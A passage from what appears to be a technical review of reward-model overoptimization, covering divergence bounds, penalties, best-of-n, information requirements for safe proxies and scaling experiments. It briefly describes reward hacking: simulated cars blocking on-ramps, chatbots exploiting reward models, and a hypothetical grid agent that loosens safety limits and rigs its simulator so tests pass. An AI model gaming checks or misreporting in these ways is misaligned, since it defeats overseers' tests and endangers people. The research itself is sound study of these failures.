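Let u and v be the proxy and the target, measured in standard deviations from their baseline averages. Define e = u − r·v. Under the baseline, e averages zero and has a variance of 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². After selection, its average is Σ (P − Q) · e. Each term of this sum is the product of √Q · e and (P − Q)/√Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other, so

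average of e ≤ √(Σ Q·e²) · √(Σ (P − Q)²/Q) = √((1 − r²) · χ²).

The average of e is also the proxy's gain minus r times the target's gain. Rearranging gives

target's gain ≥ [proxy's gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

The two variances must be finite, and selection must not produce outcomes that never occur at baseline. The distributions don't have to be normal, and the error doesn't have to be independent of the target.

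For truncation selection, χ² = 2^b − 1. With a normally distributed proxy and r = 0.9, the results in standard deviations are:

| Selection | Proxy's gain | Guaranteed gain in the target | Actual gain if proxy and target are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 2 bits | 1.27 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 3 bits | 1.65 | 0.55 | 1.48 |
| 4 bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 1.77 |
| 5 bits | 2.25 | −0.19 | 2.03 |
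| 10 bits | 3.37 | −11.7 | 3.04 |

The guarantee is highest at 2 to 3 bits and disappears by 5, although the actual gain in the normal model keeps rising. It must eventually disappear because the proxy's gain grows roughly as √b while the subtracted term grows as 2^(b/2). A better proxy only delays this, until about 9 bits with r = 0.99.

The bound is conservative, but no bound that uses only the correlation could be much tighter. Suppose the target rises in step with the score throughout the lower 31/32 of the baseline, then drops by 2.74 standard deviations at the cutoff for the top 1/32. The correlation over the whole baseline can still be 0.9, even though the target in the top 1/32 averages 0.19 standard deviations below the baseline mean. So with a correlation of 0.9, 5 bits of selection could raise the target by 2 standard deviations or lower it by 0.2. When the guarantee is lost, the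 proxy may still work, but the correlation no longer rules out failure, and someone has to examine the top-scoring outcomes directly.

A worse proxy (a smaller r) lowers the largest possible guarantee, even though the formula divides by r, because no form of selection can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this limits the guarantee to √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. For any r between 0 and 1, they also construct a case where some policy improves both proxy and target but no policy has a positive guarantee. In another of their constructions, maximizing the guarantee leads to the best possible policy.

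### Penalties on actions and on situations

The bound suggests training a policy to maximize the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on five tasks in which training without a penalty made the true reward fall below that of the starting policy. In one, a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the target was short commutes. The self-driving cars in the simulation learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

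The usual penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, so in a task with many steps it can stay small while the outcome changes greatly. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy's choices, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty that compares only action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general. Their penalty instead compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, using a second network to estimate the ratio of these frequencies. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

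The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
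| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions only | 16.94 |

In the glucose task, including situations in the comparison accounted for most of the improvement, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. The switch mattered more in the tomato task, a small grid world. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty (0.27).

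These results are also somewhat optimistic, because finding the best penalty weight requires knowing the true reward, which developers normally can't observe. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was the score of a larger reward model, and the researchers found that a chatbot trained hard enough could exploit that model too.

### Rényi penalties under heavy tails

Quantities with heavier tails need stricter measures to control them. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, implies that a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α also limits the average of X if |X|^(α/(α−1)) has a finite average at baseline. Order 2 therefore requires a finite variance, while a limit on the largest ratio requires only a finite average, as in the quantilizer proof.

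The error with P(X > t) = 1/t² has infinite variance, so it narrowly fails the requirement for order 2. In the first table, raising the probability of a single group of extreme answers took 6.7 bits at every threshold. A selector that spread the increase over many levels of error could get the same gain with fewer bits, though the number falls extremely slowly as it adds levels. At any order above 2, a limit on the divergence also limits the gain.

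Zhang and colleagues study sub-Weibull distributions, in which the probability of a value beyond t is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale. With θ = 2 the tail is like a normal distribution's, with θ = 1 it is exponential, and with θ below 1 it can be heavy. They prove that if the proxy's scores are sub-Weibull, a policy with a Rényi divergence of D can raise the average score by at most roughly a constant times (D + another constant)^(1/θ). For θ = ½, this bound grows as the square of the divergence. When the tail is heavy, limiting KL divergence does not bound the average score in this way.

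The form of the best policy helps explain the difference. With a KL penalty, it multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which grows too fast for a heavy tail. With a limit of order α, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy normally drops every answer below some threshold t and multiplies the others by a factor proportional to

(U − t)^(1/(α−1)).

At order 2 the factor rises linearly above the threshold. At very high orders it is almost flat, so the policy approaches a quantilizer.

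Russo and Zou's bound on how far a winner's score overstates its worth has the same weakness as KL penalties. Zhang and colleagues consider a selector that picks the highest-scoring of n candidates with a probability proportional to 1/ln n and otherwise picks one at random. Suppose the probability is exactly 1/ln n and the scores have θ = ½ and an average of 2. With a million candidates, the choice gives about 1.1 bits of information on the scores by the KL measure, and the chosen score averages 17. With a trillion candidates, the information rises only to 1.2 bits, but the average rises to 31. The order-2 version of mutual information rises from 12 bits to 30, so it reflects the growing influence of extreme scores.

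Even without a penalty, best-of-n has a Rényi divergence of at most log₂ n bits at every order, because it never makes an answer more than n times as likely. Under sub-Weibull tails, the average score therefore grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ).

The theorem doesn't cover the power-law errors of the previous section, because their tails are heavier than those of any sub-Weibull distribution. Its bound on the score's gain also doesn't shrink to zero as the divergence does, so it can't show that a nearly unchanged model has a nearly unchanged score. Zhang and colleagues leave open how tight the constants are and how to choose the order.

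### Training with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties with the heavy-tailed training scores from the previous section, which they made by raising a reward model's scores to high powers. They trained a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps. Every ten steps, they scored its answers to 128 held-out prompts with a stronger reward model, which stood in for the target. The stronger model's score collapsed under the KL penalty, but it typically rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The same happened when they created the heavy tails by adding random noise to the scores.

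They also tried the penalties in the attack on Skywork-Reward-V2 described in the previous section. That attack follows TOMPA, a method from an earlier paper. They used 5,000 prompts, with eight answers each. With penalties of order 2 and order 4, Skywork's score and that of a separate reward model tended to rise together and then flatten, instead of separating as they had under the KL penalty. The order 4 penalty reduced the extreme scores more than the order 2 penalty did.

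It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty rather than its strength. The researchers used the same penalty coefficient, β = 1, for every order. A Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders penalized any given model at least as heavily as KL did. A larger coefficient on KL might also have prevented some of the collapse. In both experiments the target was another reward model, so the experiments could not detect errors that the proxy and the target share.

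The theorem on proxy growth is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' threshold theorem, in which heavy-tailed errors eventually leave the target at its baseline, because the two results concern different quantities. Suppose half of a model's answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0), and the grader adds an independent sub-Weibull error X with P(X > t) = exp(−√t). Keeping the top half by score raises the share of right answers to 66%. Keeping only the top 1 in 1,024 lowers it to 52%, even though the average score rises from 2.5 before selection to 64.

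The Rényi divergence in the second case is exactly 10 bits at every order, and the average score is finite, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies, but almost all of the increase in score is error. Limiting how much the proxy can grow keeps scores from growing without bound, but it doesn't guarantee that the target will increase at all.

### What coverage allows best-of-n to achieve

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) examine how close any method of choosing among a model's answers can come to an ideal policy. They consider both the grader's error and coverage, which is the average of P/Q over the ideal policy's answers, or 1 + χ². If a sixteenth of the baseline's answers are right, and the ideal policy gives only right answers, in proportion to their baseline frequencies, the coverage is 16.

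Huang and colleagues prove that any method will, in some cases, fall short of the ideal policy by at least ¼ · ε · √coverage, where ε is the grader's root-mean-square error at baseline. With an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a coverage of 16, this minimum is 0.05. More computation can't remove the shortfall, because the method has no access to the true reward.

Grader error can also do more harm in best-of-n as n grows. By the quantilizer argument, the grader's average squared error on the chosen answers is at most n·ε², so its average error on them is at most √n · ε. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 for 16 samples and reaches 1, the whole scale, for 400. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst cases the loss does grow at about this rate. But too few samples may miss the good answers, so n has to balance the two risks. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks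 only as ε^(2/3), so making the grader's error 1,000 times smaller would reduce the shortfall about 100 times.

This disadvantage largely disappears if the ideal policy doesn't make any answer much more likely than its coverage indicates. Tasks with only right and wrong answers meet this condition, since an ideal policy can raise the probability of every right answer by the same factor. When the condition holds, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible guarantee.

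In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, a method that separates the two and penalizes chi-squared divergence with weight β. It uses a sample of answers to estimate a score threshold, then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. This is the straight-line reweighting of order 2. Once the sample is large enough, drawing more answers can't push performance below a fixed guaranteed level.

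Rejection sampling would need far more samples under a KL penalty than under a chi-squared penalty. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, it takes on the order of 20 samples under a chi-squared penalty, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but can take about e²⁰, or 485 million, under a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues tried both methods with several small language models, including Phi-3-Mini. The table shows how much each method changed Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on grade-school math problems, as a percentage of its accuracy without selection.

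| Grader | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With two other problem sets included, the new method had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons with this model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the new method, because the researchers chose its best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With OASST, best-of-n improved accuracy at smaller n before it began to do harm.

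By the usual formula, best-of-8,192 applies up to 11.6 bits of selection, regardless of the grader. With OASST, that much selection made the model less accurate than it was with no selection, while with ArmoRM it produced the largest improvement in the table.

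## How much a proxy must say about the target

The same 11.6 bits of selection did harm with one grader and a lot of good with another, so the difference must come from the graders. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the target a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their answer is also in bits, but it measures the information in the proxy rather than the strength of selection.

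### The designer's message

In their model, a designer builds an agent whose actions in some environment produce an outcome, which is a complete course of events, such as everything that happens on a power grid over several years. The target V gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. Nobody can write V down in full, so the designer sends the agent a message, such as code, written principles or a set of human judgments, that determines the proxy U. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy, or plan of action, with the highest average U.

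Marklund and colleagues study proxies that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist objectives. Their results don't cover objectives that score the actions themselves, as when a model learns to imitate people.

Before the message arrives, V could be any of a vast number of functions, and the mutual information I(V; U) is the number of bits the proxy reveals about which one it is. A k-bit message can take at most 2^k values, so it can carry at most k bits of information about V. The proxy depends on V only through the message, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about V than the message does. The message must therefore be at least I(V; U) bits long. Allowing messages to vary in length barely lowers this limit. If a proxy contains a million bits of information about V, the message must still average at least about 999,979 bits.

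Mutual information, like KL divergence, does not measure whether optimization helps or harms the target. The proxy −V ranks every outcome backwards, yet it contains exactly as much information about V as V itself does. A proxy may therefore need some minimum number of bits about V to be safe, but no number of bits guarantees that it is.

### Acting at random and pursuing an arbitrary goal

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the target can only act more or less at random. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and stays on the floor, which is useless but harmless. They call the best average such an agent can achieve the "contemporary value".

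The other agent understands its environment perfectly but maximizes a goal unrelated to V, such as an untrained network's ratings of camera images. A superintelligent robot with this goal would rearrange the world to produce the highest-rated images, and people would probably hate the result. The average target under this agent is called the "primordial value". Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the two values and call any average below it catastrophic.

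The danger from a software agent for a power grid comes from its competence. An agent that acts at random will get almost no code changes accepted. A highly capable agent whose proxy rewards few outages and passed simulation tests can loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its proxy score improves while the risk of a major blackout grows.

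The argument works only if the present world is much better than the one an agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons to expect this: people have already improved their surroundings, they continue to do so, and evolution has adapted them to conditions on Earth, such as the oxygen in the air. An agent could undo these benefits without intending harm.

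### The theorem and its toy case

The main theorem uses three numbers:

- τ is the safety threshold.
- g is the arbitrary-goal level, defined as the primordial value plus half a standard deviation of the target's value when the agent pursues an arbitrary goal.
- a is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that an agent who knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments.

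If an agent that fully maximizes U is to achieve an average target of at least τ, then

I(V; U) ≥ D(τ‖g) / a,

where D(τ‖g) is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

D(τ‖g) = τ · log₂(τ/g) + (1 − τ) · log₂[(1 − τ)/(1 − g)].

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that V is unrelated to what the agent can attain.

Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a toy case. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe (V = 1), the rest are unsafe (V = 0), and each outcome is attainable in one environment out of a million. This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer has to send the message without knowing which group. The agent then finds the attainable group and brings about the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The proxy therefore has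 to rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the million groups.

In any one group, an outcome chosen without information about V is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits

about the values in that group. Values in different groups are independent, so information about one group is no help with another, and the bits add up to 2.3 million. The designer can't save bits by making the proxy very good in some groups and poor in others, because KL divergence is convex: the average cost over the groups is at least the cost of the average success rate. (The half standard deviation in g is unnecessary here. The general proof needs it to allow for outcomes with negative values.)

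A file of 2.3 million bits takes up about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. More extreme inputs raise the minimum, but the arbitrary-goal level matters only through its logarithm:

| Arbitrary-goal level g (with τ = 0.5) | Highest attainability a | Minimum information | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 0.3 gigabytes |
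| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 14 billion bits | 1.7 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a billion | 165 billion bits | 21 gigabytes |

A reward model with 7 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 112 billion bits, so it has room for the first three amounts. Getting that much relevant information into the model is harder. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons if these were the proxy's only source of information. But a reward model usually starts from a language model trained on trillions of words, and what people write reveals a great deal about what they want.

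### Whether a safe proxy needs a million terabytes

Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures for their coding agent. An outcome in this example is a complete record of future prompts, data and program logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of safe records. Specifying that plan would then take millions or billions of terabytes, which they call prohibitive.

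The theorem gives totals on the order of a million terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, only for very different inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, an attainability of one in a million would require an arbitrary-goal level of about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, and an arbitrary-goal level of 0.01 would require an attainability of about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁸.

The terabytes per record are hard to justify. On the paper's interpretation, the KL term reflects the number of bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which depends on the share of outcomes that are safe. If one in a billion is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 30 bits, regardless of how long the records are. Terabytes are necessary only to single out one particular record. If a record's safety depends on one megabyte of its content, 8 million bits are enough to identify a safe one, provided one exists.

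Almost all strings of a trillion bytes are gibberish, so sensible and safe records are a tiny share of the total. But the agent can't produce most of those strings in any environment, and ruling them out takes knowledge of the environment, which the agent already has in this model.

A very low attainability is easier to believe. No agent controls every timestamp in a year of logs, so its chance of producing one exact record may well be below 1 in 10¹⁸. If so, the theorem requires an enormous amount of information, but only because it treats the values of any two records as unrelated. Learning that one record is safe would then reveal nothing about another that differs by one timestamp.

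Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem allows some generalization by sorting outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it.

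Marklund and colleagues argue that a could remain just as small. They consider environments without chance and assume that all outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, so reaching the cell is as hard as reaching any single outcome in it. They call this assumption an extreme form of the natural idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

However, equally attainable outcomes can be attainable in different environments. Suppose a cell contains ten million records that differ only in their timestamps, and each is attainable in one environment out of a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one of them in 99.995% of environments. If all cells are like this, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Timestamps seem closer to this case, since a given environment usually allows only one value.

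The coding example therefore doesn't show that a safe proxy is out of reach. Estimating how much information a safe proxy needs requires knowing how far human judgments about some outcomes carry over to others, which the theorems take as an input. People's preferences also follow rules that apply across cells. For example, "no blackouts" is a short message that determines the value of countless records.

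### What full maximization adds

An agent that ignores its proxy and acts at random achieves the contemporary value with no information about V. The bits in the theorem are therefore needed to maximize the proxy safely, and an agent that does not fully maximize it may need far fewer.

The model also fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead ask the designer about doubtful outcomes, receive corrections as it acts, or infer preferences from its surroundings. The theorem rules out the last option by assuming that V is unrelated to what is attainable. Yet in a later paper they stress that the present state of the world reveals a lot about what people want, for the same reasons that it is better than an arbitrary state.

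Current AI systems also differ from the model because developers usually stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy the systems with fixed weights, so they don't explicitly maximize any objective while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such systems are safe.

### Goldilocks' Law

Limited optimization can still help when the proxy contains too little information for full maximization. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: for any positive information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some positive amount of pressure raise the average target above its current value. The optimization is KL-penalized, with the best uninformed policies as the baseline and pressure λ = 1/β. The only condition is that some of those policies may turn out better than others.

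The proof uses the proxy U = η·V + noise, where the noise is independent of V and η is a small positive number. Making η smaller brings the mutual information as close to zero as desired. When λ rises slightly above zero, each policy gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its proxy score is above or below average. The noise raises good and bad policies equally often, so on average it cancels out, and the target rises at an initial rate of

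η · Var(V),

where Var(V) is the variance of the target among the baseline policies. This rate is positive whenever the policies differ.

The gain may be tiny. If the target has a standard deviation of 0.1 among the baseline policies and η is 0.1, the initial gain is 0.001 per unit of λ. The proof covers only the slope at zero, so it doesn't give the value of λ at which the target peaks or falls below its starting level.

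The law also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. If the proxy is the negative of the target (U = −V), the target falls from the first bit of pressure. For any given proxy, the target's initial rate of change is the covariance of proxy and target under the baseline. This follows from an exact formula for the target's gain in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026).

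Aouad and colleagues come closer to locating the limit, in a model that also has independent values. The values of possible answers are normal with standard deviation σ, a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the designer supplies M comparisons between pairs of answers. For a KL divergence of D nats, they prove that

target's gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{D, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with D is the square-root limit for normal errors. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The designer has revealed nothing about the rest, so the most anyone can do with this information is pick the best of those 2pM. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit is 7.6 nats, or 11 bits, and doubling the data raises it by about one bit.

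This model connects the information in a proxy to the pressure it can support, but it doesn't describe a catastrophe, because an answer we know nothing about is worth as much on average as a baseline answer. In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome we know nothing about is much worse than the starting point, so the same excess pressure would do far more harm.

### Proxies that leave something out

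A proxy can also contain complete information about some things people value and none about others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world consists of several desirable attributes, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The proxy includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The target is the sum of ad revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D), and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, and the designers choose A + B as the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with little revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being:

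| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the target | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back at the starting level | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The target loses nearly 12% of its value during the last 1% of the proxy's rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further.

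That alone needn't be bad, so they look for a condition that guarantees harm. Their condition, compactness, means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They prove that compactness holds exactly when optimizing any such proxy can push the target below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

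Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In his example, the target is happiness x plus beauty y, where neither can fall below zero and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The proxy is x alone, and maximizing it leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the target ends at 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if x and y both start at 3, but a rise from 4 if they both start at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't predict whether the target will rise or fall.

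The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every target that has a worst possible value. If we convert Neth's target to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states, the new target violates compactness, but the proxy is just as harmful. Marklund and colleagues' target, which never falls below −1, would also fail the condition.

Neth proposes two replacements:

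- Minimal Balance holds if every state that is best for the target has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Full optimization of the proxy then misses the best state.
- Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimization then ends below the starting point.

Minimal Balance holds for both of Neth's starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for the one where the target falls. Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommender example, a state with no diversity, or one with no well-being, could still reach a total of 17.3 if the system balanced the other three attributes. Actual Balance therefore fails, yet optimizing A + B lowers the target from 16 to 14.14 because it sacrifices both omitted attributes.

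Neth's results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, describe only the end of optimization. He points out that predicting how soon a proxy fails would require further assumptions about the path optimization takes, so neither condition can be converted into a safe number of bits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage, the designer builds the proxy from the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources, and the system holds the others constant. In the recommender example, optimizing A + C first raises the target from 16 to 18, and optimizing B + D next raises it to 20, the maximum. But together, these proxies include all four attributes. Neth objects that someone who could measure every attribute and its importance would hardly need a proxy. He considers it more realistic to stop whenever things start getting worse, though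 the harm can be hard to notice if it is delayed or has other possible causes.

### When one wrong value is enough

A proxy that includes everything in the target can still be unsafe to maximize fully. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that equals the true reward except at an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a step toward the final one. At the intermediate goal, the proxy gives a twentieth of the final reward. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it gets more proxy reward per step by staying at the intermediate goal forever.

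*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for worlds with finitely many states. Suppose developers test an agent until it values all but a small fraction of states exactly as people do. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass with a single permitted error. In the paper's example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1.

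With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still choose the crash. The theorem shows that such agents can pass the test, not that training tends to produce them. Extra information would help only if it concerned the one setting the agent has wrong. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about human feedback. When two possible reward functions differ only on a set of hard cases, a limited number of queries may not distinguish them, but being able to direct queries to those cases overcomes the problem.

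Cross and colleagues also recommend limiting the optimization pressure, for example with quantilizers. At 10 bits of selection, a quantilizer would choose the crash only about one time in a thousand.

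## Experiments that raised the pressure and tracked the target

Theory alone can't determine how a real proxy behaves under pressure, because that depends on errors nobody can inspect in full. Experiments can, but they need a reliable value for the target at every level of pressure, and getting one from people takes an enormous number of ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human raters and defined its scores as the target, so they could measure the target as often as they liked.

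### A reward model in place of people

This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. A gold score of 0 is the starting model's average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

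The paper lists the answers that a small proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranks a tornado far above a sponge. The gold model is also imperfect, since it ranks a pothole above a sponge. Scores for single questions vary erratically like this, but averages over many questions form smooth curves. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the experiment covers the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

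### Two curves and their peaks

The formulas for these curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between proxies. If b were zero, the gold score would grow in proportion to d, much as the target does in the normal model. The b term bends the curve downward. Gao and colleagues attribute this term mostly to extremal Goodhart, since the proxy's scores become less reliable as answers move away from its training data.

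The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d for best-of-n and a − b·ln d − b for reinforcement learning. Setting each slope to zero and solving for d gives the location of the peak, and inserting that value into the curve's formula gives its height.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | d = a/(2b) | ln d = a/b − 1 |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·d |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

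Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats (9 bits), or about 1,400 samples. If b were 10% smaller, the peak would be at about 6,100 samples. The peak is even more sensitive to b in reinforcement learning. With a/b = 2, it is at 7.4 nats, and making b 10% smaller moves it to 11.5 nats.

Such mistakes reduce the gain only slightly, though, because the curves are flat near the peak. Someone who stopped at 1,400 samples when the true peak was at 6,100 would still get 99% of the possible gain.

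Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the formula still fit. It had correctly predicted how the curve would continue, but this did not test whether it could predict a peak before one was observed. They did not test their reinforcement learning formula this way. They chose it after trying several others, and it can't be right near the start of the curve, where its slope is infinite.

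They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. For best-of-n, the score looked roughly linear in d, but a straight line fit it poorly. Extrapolations were too low for both methods.

### Reward-model size, data and model size

Larger proxies overoptimized less. Both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, except in reinforcement learning, where *a* could be held fixed across proxy sizes and only *b* changed. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the highest gold score that a proxy of a given size would reach.

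More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues have since found a rule for the height of the peak. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to n = 8,192 answers per prompt (11.6 bits). For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. This score rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. R² was between 0.97 and 0.99, and it stayed above 0.94 when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. For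 the smallest proxy, though, ln M fit almost as well as √(ln M) (0.990 against 0.992).

The rule gives the height of the peak but not its location, so Aouad and colleagues found the location by trying many values of n. They simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of answers, so the result still needs to be tested in actual training.

The size of the model under optimization mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

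Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in the rounds add up to d, splitting the training into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k. At the old peak, where the score is b·d, four rounds would more than double the score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

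### Why KL divergence is not a common scale

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. A developer who stopped reinforcement learning at the KL divergence where the gold score peaked under best-of-n, using the same proxy, would stop much too early. This is why Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence.

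Within a single method, KL divergence predicted the gold score well. In reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on the divergence reached, whatever the size of the KL penalty. A penalty made the model stop diverging sooner, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore ran all their other experiments without a penalty, though they warned that their finding about the penalty may depend heavily on training settings.

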